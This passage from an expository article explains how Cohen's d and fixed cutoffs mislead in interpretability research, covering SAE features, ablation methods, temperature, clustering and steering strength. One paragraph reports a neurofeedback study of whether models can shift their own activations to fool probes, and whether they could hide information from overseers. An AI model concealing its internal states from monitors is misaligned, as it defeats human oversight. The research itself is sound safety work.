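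If a = b = 1, λ = 0.4, and there are 100 other directions, the cue drops from 1 to 0.8. The values along the other directions are typically about 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, so most of them become zero. The cue keeps 64 percent of its squared size, while the other directions together keep only about 1 percent of theirs. Real SAEs are more complicated, and the researchers present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of training. Still, the model makes phrase detectors a likely rival explanation, which researchers should test before they call something a reasoning feature.

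### Treating a readout as control

Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes take a successful readout of a property as evidence that they can control it. In brains, too, readout can succeed without control. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could read out an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the object.

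Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study in which language models compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with what the methods behind them could show. About half of the claims (53.5 percent, or 47 percent under more lenient coding) could be read as stronger than the method allowed. Most of these came from experiments that intervened on the model, typically patching studies that referred to "the circuit" when they had found *a* circuit.

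Claims based on observation alone did worse, with 23 of 36 using words like "encodes" or "computes", which the coding scheme treated as claims about a mechanism. Many authors use "encodes" loosely to mean that a property can be read out, and Joshi and colleagues caution against treating these rates as evidence that the findings are unreliable. They do not report separately how many authors claimed control on the basis of a readout, so we can't tell from the pilot how common that mistake is.

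### Large differences as a filter

Researchers can still use d to narrow thousands of features down to a few worth testing, though how well it works as a filter depends on what they are looking for. Ma and colleagues recommend treating such differences as hypotheses.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, provide some support for filtering. They looked for SAE features that predicted when two Gemma 3 models would answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They removed features that tracked superficial properties, such as the correct answer's letter or the prompt's layout, and kept those whose directions pointed toward or away from the right answer. They then changed the remaining features one at a time, at the question or answer-option tokens. This changed the gap between the logits of the right answer and the best wrong one more than changing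 randomly chosen active features did, and it corrected wrong answers more often. But the answers rarely changed, and the direction of the effect was unstable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

The advantage over random features came from a filter with several stages. Selecting features only by how well they predict errors would have let through many unsuitable ones. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted an earlier method that selects features for predicting errors, 95.5 percent of its features failed their check for superficial properties.

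The text that activates a feature is a poor guide to how the feature will steer a model. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score is high when the words that activate a feature match the words its direction is associated with. The output score is high when boosting the feature makes the model more likely to produce those words. Few features scored high on both. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but boosting it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Boosting another feature, which had an input score of zero and a high output score, made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

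Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. On the benchmark they used, that figure compares their filtered results with scores published by other researchers. Their own run without the filter scored higher than those published results, and the improvement over that run was about 1.9-fold at one layer and 1.2-fold at another. Even the smaller gain suggests that researchers who want to steer a model should choose features by their effect on its output. The input score differs from d, but neither measures that effect, because both depend only on what activates the feature.

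A researcher who filters features by d has little need for Cohen's labels. Time and computing power limit how many features can be tested, so a ranking is enough. Ma and colleagues took the top 100 features regardless of their d values, which averaged only 0.675 in one configuration. A threshold of 0.8 would have discarded many of those features without any evidence that they were worse candidates than those above the cutoff. Researchers would have to run the same tests on randomly chosen features to find out whether ranking by d helps.

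## What the standard deviation means inside a model

Cohen's d is a difference between means divided by a standard deviation, so a smaller standard deviation raises d just as a bigger difference would. In psychology, the standard deviation comes mostly from differences between people. Psychologists choose whom to recruit, but they don't decide how much people differ, so two teams that sample the same population should find roughly the same standard deviation. A language model, by contrast, produces the same activations each time it is given the same prompt without random sampling, apart from rounding errors. To get a standard deviation, researchers have to vary the prompts, the random seed of a training run, the random sampling of the model's output words, or the token positions at which they read the activations.

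### The same shift on different prompts

Suppose that ablating an attention head lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 0.5. One researcher measures this on a varied collection of questions, where the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2.5, and gets a d of 0.2. Another uses copies of a single sentence that differ only in the name of a store. The standard deviation there is 0.05, so d is 10. The ablation divides the odds of the right answer by about 1.65 in both experiments, and d differs only because the prompts do.

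Even with the prompts fixed, there are two spreads to choose from. The researcher measures each prompt with and without the head, and can divide either by the spread between prompts or by the spread of the change. If both sets of scores have standard deviation s and correlate at r, then

standard deviation of the change = s√(2(1 − r))

With s = 2.5 and r = 0.98, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.5, so d rises from 0.2 to 1. The effect goes from small to large, although the texts and the ablation are the same.

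This choice matters for the neurofeedback experiment described earlier, in which Aoki and colleagues judged models' control over their own activations to be small. They compared each sentence with itself under opposite scoring rules and used those pairs in their significance test. To calculate d, however, they divided the shift by the pooled standard deviation across about 250 different sentences. The same shift would therefore have given a higher d if the probe's scores had varied less across sentences. The researchers infer that current models may be less able to hide information from overseers than earlier work implied, but a monitor with a fixed alarm level would respond to the raw shift, not to d.

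Similar values of d can also come from different raw effects. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied wrong answers that begin with a correct first token. They used entropy to measure the model's uncertainty about the second token, and compared answers that were still correct at that token with answers that had already gone wrong. The gap in entropy was 1.75 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.49 in one with 70 billion. The values of d were nearly the same, 1.26 and 1.31, because entropy varied much less in the larger model. Readers can use d to judge how well entropy separates the two kinds of answer, but they need the raw gap to know how much the model's uncertainty differed between them.

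### Temperature and random seeds

A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each token. The model divides its logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes it choose its favorite almost every time. Imagine a model that answers a survey question with either 4 or 5. Under condition A the logit for 4 is higher by 1, and under condition B the logit for 5 is higher by 1:

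| Temperature | Answers "5" in A | Answers "5" in B | Pooled standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 27% | 73% | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 0.007 | 148 |

The logits are identical in every row. From the first row to the last, the difference in average answers roughly doubles, while the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 65.

Real experiments show the same pattern. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had four models answer the questions from 14 psychology experiments, 1,000 times for each setup. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, they found 12 effect sizes above 4, the largest being 21.6. They took the experiments from a human replication project in which no effect exceeded 2. Sometimes a model gave the same answer every time, so there was no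 spread to divide by and no effect size to report. A high temperature doesn't solve the problem because it also produces nonsense, and at 1.5 one model gave usable answers for only 5 of the 14 experiments. In three cases, changing the temperature turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one.

Psychologists call this narrow spread *restricted variance*. It can occur at ordinary temperatures too, because training pushes models toward a narrow range of acceptable answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of language-model research in psychology, gives the example of a manipulation that significantly shifts a model's moral ratings even though they all fall within 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. If their standard deviation were 0.05, a shift of 0.1 would have a d of 2. Restricted variance may also help explain why, as *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates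 in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes, models often produce larger effects than people do in the same experiment.

Researchers can shrink the spread further by averaging several answers to each question. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variation in a model's scores into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from differences between questions, and prediction variance from different answers to the same question. Psychologists can rarely measure prediction variance, because people remember having answered before. Researchers studying a model can reduce it by averaging many answers to each question. If the data variance is 1, the prediction variance is 3 and the raw effect is 0.6, then with one answer per question the total variance is 4, the standard deviation is 2 and d is 0.3. With the average of 30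 answers per question, the variance falls to 1 + 3/30 = 1.1, and d rises to 0.57. Averaging is good practice, and Sida Wang recommends it because it lets researchers detect smaller differences between models. But it also moves this effect from small to medium, so a reported d means little unless the researcher says how many answers went into each score.

Studies that compare ways of training SAEs often divide the difference in scores by the standard deviation across random seeds (repeated training runs). *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) computes Cohen's d this way. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which proposes a new way for an SAE to score its features, reports an 8 percent gain in variance explained as 41.7 standard deviations, based on three seeds. It also tests how accurately a probe can classify texts using a single SAE feature. The standard design scored 0.667 ± 0.003,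 and two versions of the new one scored 0.808 ± 0.006 and 0.813 ± 0.013. If the plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations, d is about 30 for the first version and 15 for the second. The second version has a slightly larger gain but half the d because its scores varied more across the three runs.

With values like these, the gain will probably recur if someone retrains the SAE. The 14-point difference is more useful than the 30 standard deviations for deciding whether the gain is worth having. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Its 95 percent confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

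### How a study arrived at d = 10.98

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five language models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with between zero and eight worked examples in the prompt. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score rose from 0.525 with no examples to 0.866 with two. F1 combines the share of a topic's articles that the model finds with the share of its guesses for that topic that are right. The reported d was 10.98, more than 13 times Cohen's cutoff for a large effect.

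The researchers attribute the value partly to the size of the gain and partly to a near-zero spread without examples, where the model failed very consistently, and they warn readers not to treat the value as precise. Restricted variance could produce such a number, but their other figures suggest a different cause. The 95 percent interval for the score without examples runs from 0.46 to 0.59, wider than the interval with two examples, 0.82 to 0.91.

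A d of 10.98 for a gain of 0.341 implies a denominator of about 0.031, which is close to the standard errors implied by the two intervals, 0.033 and 0.023. A standard error measures the uncertainty of an average, and for 200 articles it is about 14 times smaller than the standard deviation between articles. If we count each article as right or wrong and treat F1 as plain accuracy, the standard deviation between articles is about 0.43, and d is 0.8.

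Results from two other models support this reading. Their gains have reported d values of 1.70 and 2.14, very large on the study's own scale, but p-values of 0.23 and 0.12. With 200 articles in each condition, a true d of 1.70 would have given a p-value far below 0.0001. So Dwivedi and Soni probably divided by a standard error, although the formula in their paper uses a standard deviation. The raw scores still show clearly that two examples turned a poor classifier into a fairly good one.

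### What counts as one observation

In most psychology experiments, each participant is one independent observation. A researcher can get a thousand answers from a model in minutes, but these answers are not equivalent to a thousand participants. Lin (2026) distinguishes three units in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. The unit of observation is a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that the researcher samples or manipulates independently, such as a prompt condition, a session or a model. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. If a researcher queries each of several models 20 times and averages each model's responses, the unit of analysis is the model, however many responses they collected.

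In interpretability, the right unit depends on the claim. If the claim is that a head copies names in GPT-2 Small, the model is fixed and the independent units are prompts, or templates if the prompts are variations on a few templates. If the claim is that a certain kind of SAE finds better features, the units are training runs. A claim about language models in general needs many models. Ma and colleagues classified 1,400 selected features, but these came from only a few models, and the same feature could appear in more than one list. Their percentages describe those models well but are much weaker evidence about others.

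Miscounting the units mainly distorts the confidence interval. Suppose a researcher fills 50 templates with 20 sets of names each, making 1,000 prompts, and two prompts from the same template correlate at ρ = 0.5. With m prompts per template, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5

The 1,000 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 95 independent ones, and an interval that ignores the templates is about 3.2 times too narrow. Lin cites an analysis of language-model evaluations in which standard errors were at least three times too small for this reason.

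### Why rare features get a low d

SAE features are silent on most text, and this alone can keep d low. Take a feature that fires at one fixed value, a, on a fraction p of the target texts and never fires on the other texts. Its mean is pa in the target group and 0 in the other group. The variances are a²p(1 − p) and 0, and for groups of equal size the pooled variance is their average. So

d = pa / √(a²p(1 − p)/2) = √(2p/(1 − p))

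The value a cancels, which leaves only the firing rate:

| Target texts on which the feature fires | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 11.1% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 24.2% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 0.75 |

This feature fires only on target texts, but it must fire on about 24 percent of them before its effect counts as large by Cohen's labels. A real feature would need to fire more often because its strength varies from text to text, which increases the standard deviation and lowers d.

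A feature is often useful because it fires rarely. Suppose the target texts are harmful requests, and 2 percent of them ask how to make a nerve agent. A feature that fires on exactly those requests would be valuable to a safety team, but its d is 0.20. A less specific feature that fires at a fixed strength on 50 percent of harmful requests and 20 percent of harmless ones has a d of 0.66. A researcher who keeps only the top 100 features by d would probably discard the nerve-agent feature and keep the less specific one.

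The mix of texts also changes d. If a fraction w of the texts are target texts, the formula becomes √(p/(w(1 − p))). With one target text for every 99 others, the nerve-agent feature has a d of 1.43, so adding harmless texts on which the feature is inactive turns a "small" effect into a large one.

Token positions have a similar effect. If a feature fires on 40 percent of target passages, but on only one of the 64 tokens in each, taking the highest activation in each passage gives a d of 1.15. Counting every token separately lowers the firing rate to 0.6 percent and d to 0.11.

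### Other ways to report size

The simplest remedy is to report effects in raw units, such as logits or percentage points, since adding near-identical prompts can't inflate them. Raw effects still need context, because the same change in logits can change a probability by very different amounts. With two possible answers, a 0.5 increase in one answer's logit relative to the other's raises its probability from 50 to 62 percent, but from 1 percent to only 1.6 percent.

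Rank-based measures such as AUC can't reach absurd values, because they stop at 1, but they still depend on the prompts. In the ablation example, assuming normal distributions, the same half-logit shift has an AUC of 0.56 on varied questions and almost exactly 1 on the copied sentence. AUC doesn't help with rare features either, as the table shows, because it treats all texts where the feature doesn't fire as tied. For such features, it is more informative to report how often the feature fires on target texts and what share of the texts it fires on are target texts. That share also depends on how common the target is in the collection.

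A researcher can also name the population of prompts that the spread should represent, such as a random sample of the requests a deployed model receives. This gives the standard deviation a meaning again, but the choice of population can affect which mechanisms are measured as well as the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) find in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits for the same task. A spread calculated over many templates may therefore mix several mechanisms, and using a single template may miss all but one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats a component's causal effect as a quantity that varies from input to input. On that view, the spread is part of the result and should be reported with the average.

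Intervals that account for clustering correct the false precision of counting each response as a participant. Lin says the usual method becomes unreliable with fewer than about 20 clusters, and recommends treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. These intervals also don't determine which standard deviation to use as the denominator, so a d of 10 from one repeated sentence is still 10 however carefully the interval is computed.

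Researchers still need a common scale to compare thousands of features, and d is a reasonable candidate. One SAE feature may typically fire at 2 and another at 200, so a raw difference of 1 is large relative to the first and small relative to the second. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) converts activations to standard deviations from the mean before searching for features that predict a concept. The search uses a regression that penalizes large coefficients, so without the conversion it would tend to select features with large raw activations.

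The common scale also has side effects. A feature that fires at a fixed value on 1 percent of all texts is about 10 standard deviations above its mean whenever it fires. The nerve-agent feature fires this way when the two groups are the same size, although its d is only 0.20. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing features on a shared measure, such as how far ablating each one moves the same logit.

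Psychologists partly solve this problem for IQ by dividing gains by a standard deviation of 15, which comes from a large reference sample, instead of by the standard deviation in their own study. Interpretability researchers could likewise choose a reference collection of text for a given model and publish each feature's standard deviation on it, so that studies of that model could divide by the same values. They would need new reference values for every model and every SAE, and they would still have to decide how many standard deviations matter.

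## How the choice of intervention changes the size of an effect

Choosing a standard deviation settles only the denominator of d. The numerator, the raw effect, also depends on the researcher's choices. For an ablation it is

effect = m(normal run) − m(run with ã in place of a)

Here a is the component's activation, ã is the value the researcher replaces it with, and m is the measure of the output, such as the logit difference. Changing ã, m or the strength of the intervention can change the effect as much as choosing a different component would. The rest of the network may also react to the intervention. The claim that a head has a large effect is therefore incomplete until the researcher names the intervention and the measure.

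### What replaces the activation

*Zero ablation* sets a component's activation to zero. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the component's average activation over some reference texts. *Resample ablation*, also called activation patching, replaces it with the component's activation on a different prompt.

Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit difference on the test prompts, 2.5 on average over a set of reference texts, and 1.75 on altered test prompts with the names changed. If nothing else in the network reacts, and the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2.5 across prompts, the same head can earn any of Cohen's labels:

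| Replacement | Fall in logit difference | d | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 1.2 | Large |
| Activation from the altered prompt | 1.25 | 0.5 | Medium |
| Average over reference texts | 0.5 | 0.2 | Small |

These results are all correct, but they measure different things. Zero ablation measures everything the head contributes, including what it adds to almost any text, while mean ablation measures only what it adds beyond its usual contribution. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain the difference with the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation suits those who want only the part that picks the right name.

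Miller and colleagues also tested a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program, so they could check results against the correct circuit. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling this connection changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the program. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier researchers had graded three circuit-finding algorithms, all based on resampling, against the connections needed under zero ablation, and the algorithms had seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the connections needed under resampling, and made all three work on connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

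An estimate designed for a different intervention may distort the sizes of effects more than it hides the strongest ones. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's motion vision small enough to ablate each of its 604 groups of connections separately. He replaced each group's signal with its average over other stimuli and compared the measured effects with two fast estimates. The estimate designed for zero ablation had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the measured effects, while the one designed for mean replacement reached 0.872. Both still separated influential connections from the rest well, with AUCs of 0.933 and 0.970 respectively. The zero-ablation estimate would therefore have given a useful shortlist, but a cutoff applied to its values would have meant little.

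### One circuit, many recovery scores

The best-studied example is the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, which reproduced 87 percent of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues ablated everything else. They replaced the activation of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the useful clue that one of the names occurs twice. They also tried zero ablation, but found the results noisy.

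Miller and colleagues identified six choices in a test like this:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them
- what to put in place of the activation
- at which tokens to intervene
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. When Miller and colleagues varied some of the choices for the GPT-2 Small circuit, its score changed greatly. Recovery was lower with resampling than with averaging, and lower when they ablated at every token position than when they respected the positions named in the circuit. Recovery also rose with the number of reference sentences in the average. In a post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, they report that they could reproduce the 87 percent by averaging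 over only about four sentences. They suspect that the original code had split its reference sentences among the 15 templates by mistake.

The largest change came from ablating connections instead of whole heads, which raised average recovery to nearly 150 percent. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of connections, so this is arguably the better test of their claim. The higher score is a worse result because the circuit's logit difference was about 50 percent too large instead of 13 percent too small. Most studies still ablate whole components, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). This is a weaker test because intact components can use connections the researchers never identified.

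Recovery also varied widely between prompts, exceeding 10,000 percent on some, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The overall figure therefore depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 4 and 0.6. Dividing the averages gives 2.3 / 2.6, or 88 percent. Averaging the two recoveries, 80 and 300 percent, gives 190 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, while Miller and colleagues consider the average of the recoveries more natural. Dividing the averages is safer because a few prompts with tiny denominators can't dominate the result, but it hides how badly the circuit matches the model on individual prompts.

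The choice of output measure matters as well. When Wang and colleagues repeated both names in the sentence to confuse the model, they recorded three measures of the same failure:

| Measure | Ordinary sentences | Both names repeated | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.55 | 1.23 | 65% |
| Probability of the right name | 0.49 | 0.36 | 27% |
| Share of prompts favoring the right name | 99.3% | 76.6% | 23% |

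A rule that counts a 50 percent fall as large would apply only to the first row. Someone who wants to know how often the model will make a mistake should use the last row, while someone tracing a signal through the network might prefer the first, because logits add up more simply than probabilities.

### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues identified a few heads, the name movers, that copy the missing name to the output. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. They called the eight most influential of those other heads the backup name movers.

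A component can contribute a lot to a network's output and still have a small ablation effect, because other components can compensate for its removal. Suppose either of two heads can add 3 to a logit difference, and the second acts only when the first is missing. Ablating only the first head leaves the logit difference unchanged, but ablating it after the second lowers it by 3. No single number describes how much the first head matters, because its effect depends on what else the researcher has removed.

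The choice of intervention also affects the evaluation of whole circuits. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then compared the performance of the two. They performed alike when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But a search for the most damaging combinations found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 logits, close to the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The full model evidently had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked.

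Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between attention layers in models trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), researchers ablated the heads of a model with about 1 billion parameters one at a time and measured the results on a million tokens of text. For many heads in the later layers, the model partly compensated for the loss, though the logits usually still changed by a small but noticeable amount. A fixed minimum effect size for single ablations would therefore tend to exclude functions that a network performs redundantly. Researchers can reduce the problem by also ablating the likely backups, or by measuring what a head adds to the logits directly, before later components react.

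### The strength of the intervention

Steering has no natural full dose, so the researcher has to choose a strength. Mechanistic Validity, an anonymous website from 2026 that proposes standards for interpretability research, illustrates the choice with an invented example. A researcher steers a model with a direction for subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are", for instance). At each strength, the researcher records accuracy on that task and *perplexity* on general text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well:

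| Strength | Agreement accuracy | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 18.4 |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 18.5 |
| 1 | 65.4% | 18.7 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 19.1 |
| 5 | 71.8% | 21.3 |
| 10 | 71.9% | 26.7 |
| 20 | 68.1% | 41.2 |

The effect first becomes noticeable at a steering strength of about 1, the *threshold*. Accuracy reaches a *plateau* at about 5, around where the model's general ability starts to degrade. A researcher who tested only one strength would miss most of this. Strengths 2 and 20 produce similar gains, of 7.1 and 6.0 points, but at 20, perplexity has more than doubled. By Cohen's measure for proportions, the gain is 0.15 at strength 2 and 0.21 at strength 5, so increasing the steering strength alone moves it past his cutoff for a small effect.

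Pharmacologists describe the rising part of such curves with the formula

E(α) = E_max · αⁿ / (αⁿ + α₅₀ⁿ)

The effect at strength α approaches a maximum, E_max, and reaches half of it at α₅₀, while n sets the steepness. Steering only partly follows this shape. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed a simplified language model mathematically and compared the predictions with eleven real models. In their analysis, the total probability of words related to the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as strength increases. The probability of most individual words rises and then falls, peaking earlier for unrelated words than for related ones. Someone who measured a single word at high strength could therefore conclude that steering suppresses the concept it promotes. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the loss of general ability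 under strong steering to activations being pushed outside the region the model learned to handle in training.

Real measurements can be just as sensitive to strength. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering a model in ordinary chat with steering the same model as a tool-using agent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect in the agent ranged from 7 percent to 111 percent of the effect in chat, depending on the strength. Testing only one strength could therefore make the agent look nearly immune to steering or slightly more sensitive than the chatbot. The full curves are simpler to compare, since the effect reached its halfway point at a strength of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent. In another model, the agent's measured response was 0.995 at strength 30 and about zero at strength 43, where its output was no longer coherent.

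The same strength setting does not produce the same size of intervention at every layer of a network. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its steering to the typical size of the activations at each layer, which was about 75 at layer 22 of one model and 188 at layer 24. The same nominal settings therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the model's output became incoherent. A rule that fixed the strength at, say, 2 would test a different size of intervention at each layer.

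### Circuits that change with the method

The choice of intervention changes the measured effect of a given component, and it also influences which components researchers find when they use measured effects to search for a circuit.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, traces this instability to single connections. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives a standardized effect size. For the same network and task, this would typically be about 2 when the effect is measured exactly and often below 1 when it is approximated.

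The search for a circuit then amplifies these differences. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on random redraws of the data, the circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average, well below the 0.8 that they tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable. New datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts gave overlaps of about 0.79 and 0.80. Changing the search settings could lower the overlap further. In one Llama model, two versions of a method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the same task, with only three in common. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was preferable on error rate. When the researchers corrupted prompts with random noise, the circuit they found also depended on how much noise they added.

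*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows that the overlap between two models' circuits also depends on how researchers choose to measure it. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs and compared the circuits in an ordinary model with those in a model that had most of its weights fixed at zero. The overlap in connections was low and sometimes close to chance. The overlap in the top ten attention heads was high, but only because many heads had tied scores and a fixed rule decided which ones to include. For example, if the same 100 heads tie in both models, a rule that always takes the ten with the lowest numbers will select the same ten in each, while picking ten at random for each model will give one shared head on average. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap in heads fell sharply.

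Some of their conclusions held when they changed the method. For example, differences in relative circuit size between training conditions kept the same order when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. Researchers have to check which circuit claims depend on the method rather than assume that all of them do.

### A home-grown set of cutoffs

Mechanistic Validity proposes cutoffs meant for interpretability, which addresses the complaint that Cohen's numbers come from the wrong field. Under its *External Validity* standard, a circuit's effect is big enough if recovery is at least 0.70 on new prompts and the effect is at least one standard deviation above the average effect of random sets of components of the same size. The site gives no derivation for either number, and several of its factual claims are wrong, so it is useful only as an example of what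 such a proposal might look like.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E4 — Effect Magnitude* lists published recoveries of 87, 89.5 and 93 percent, which is the closest thing to a justification for the 0.70 cutoff. All three would pass it. Cohen also based his values on typical findings, but he drew on a whole field. Three successes do not show how often a wrong circuit would reach 70 percent. The rule also has no upper limit, so the GPT-2 Small circuit would pass at 150 percent as well as at 87. A sensible version would limit the distance from 100 percent in both directions and name the ablation method, but someone would still have to explain what a circuit at 70 percent is good enough for.

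The requirement of one standard deviation is lenient. If the effects of random sets follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of the sets will pass it.

For selectivity, the site divides the effect on the target task by the effect on another task and requires a ratio above 3. Its pharmacology page quotes that field's convention that anything below 10 is not selective, and describes such thresholds as "conventions, not laws". Pharmacologists usually compare the doses at which a drug acts on two targets, while the site compares the effects of one dose. Suppose both effects follow the formula above with n = 1 and the same maximum, and the half-effect strengths are 1 for the target task and 10 for the other. The ratio of doses is then always 10, but the ratio of effects is (α + 10) / (α + 1), which falls from 5.5 at strength 1 to 1.8 at strength 10, so the same intervention meets the site's cutoff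 only at the lower of these strengths.

The site's example has a further problem with units. At strength 2, it divides an accuracy gain of 7.1 percentage points by a perplexity rise of 0.7 and gets about 10, which is the pharmacological cutoff. The same data give 0.1 if accuracy is written as a fraction, and 3.0 if both changes are written as percentages of their starting values. A cutoff of 3 or 10 therefore isn't meaningful for a ratio of two different units. The example would also fail the site's rule that the effect must never fall as strength increases, because accuracy drops from 71.9 to 68.1 percent at the highest strength.

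The most instructive mistake is in Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* standard, which says that ablating the name movers cuts the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.46. The 0.46 is actually the gap between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's, and removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent. The standard calls a component necessary if removing it reduces the behavior by more than 10 percent, and it gives the name movers as an example of strong necessity. With the correct figure, these heads would count as "not necessary" on the site's scale, no different from random components, although they normally do the copying. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the same circuit makes the same mistake, describing the 87 percent recovery as an 87 percent drop.

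Some of the site's advice is sound even without cutoffs. It recommends testing at least five strengths, measuring an unrelated ability at each, and naming the ablation method along with the result. Researchers who followed this advice would give readers enough information to judge an effect.

Lin and Liu want a paper's abstract to state whether the paper makes a causal claim and name the method meant to establish it. They want the main text to list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one or say what would refute it, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. For the GPT-2 Small circuit, the list would include the assumptions about pathways mentioned earlier and the assumption that the logit difference captures the behavior of interest.

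In a follow-up audit of 30 papers, Lin and Liu report that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would rarely show up. Lin and Liu are also too harsh when they write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers, reported that these heads took over after an ablation, and devised their test of completeness in response.

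## Thresholds taken from the distribution of effects

The website Mechanistic Validity gave no derivation for its cutoffs, but researchers can derive cutoffs from data in two ways. They can collect the effects that a field has published and see where a new one ranks. Or they can repeat the measurement where the claimed mechanism is absent, such as in an untrained network, and see how large an effect still appears. The two comparisons can give different results. If a property is easy to tell from the words alone, a probe could be more accurate than 90 percent of published probes and still do no better on a trained network than on an untrained one.

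### Benchmarks built from published effects

Several researchers have based thresholds on the distribution of published effects rather than on Cohen's intuitions. In 2003 James Hemphill collected correlations from studies of psychological assessment and treatment and split them into thirds, with boundaries at r = 0.20 and 0.30, or d values of about 0.4 and 0.6. *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2016) used 708 correlations from meta-analyses. Andrey Lovakov and Elena Agadullina did similar work for social psychology. *Correlational Effect Size Benchmarks* (Bosco, Aguinis and colleagues, 2015) used 147,328 correlations from two journals of applied psychology. For education, *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) used 1,942 effects on standardized test scores from 747 randomized trials.

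| Benchmark | Measure | Basis | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | r | His impression of the field | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 |
| Hemphill | r | Boundaries between thirds | 0.20, 0.30 |
| Gignac and Szodorai | r | Boundaries between quarters | 0.11, 0.19, 0.29 |
| Bosco and colleagues | r | Boundaries between thirds | 0.09, 0.26 |
| Lovakov and Agadullina | r | Boundaries between quarters | 0.12, 0.24, 0.41 |
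| Kraft | d | Approximate boundaries between thirds | 0.05, 0.20 |

Most of these thresholds are well below Cohen's. Fewer than 3 percent of the correlations that Gignac and Szodorai collected reach 0.50, Cohen's threshold for a large effect. In Kraft's data, the median effect is 0.10 standard deviations, half of what Cohen called small.

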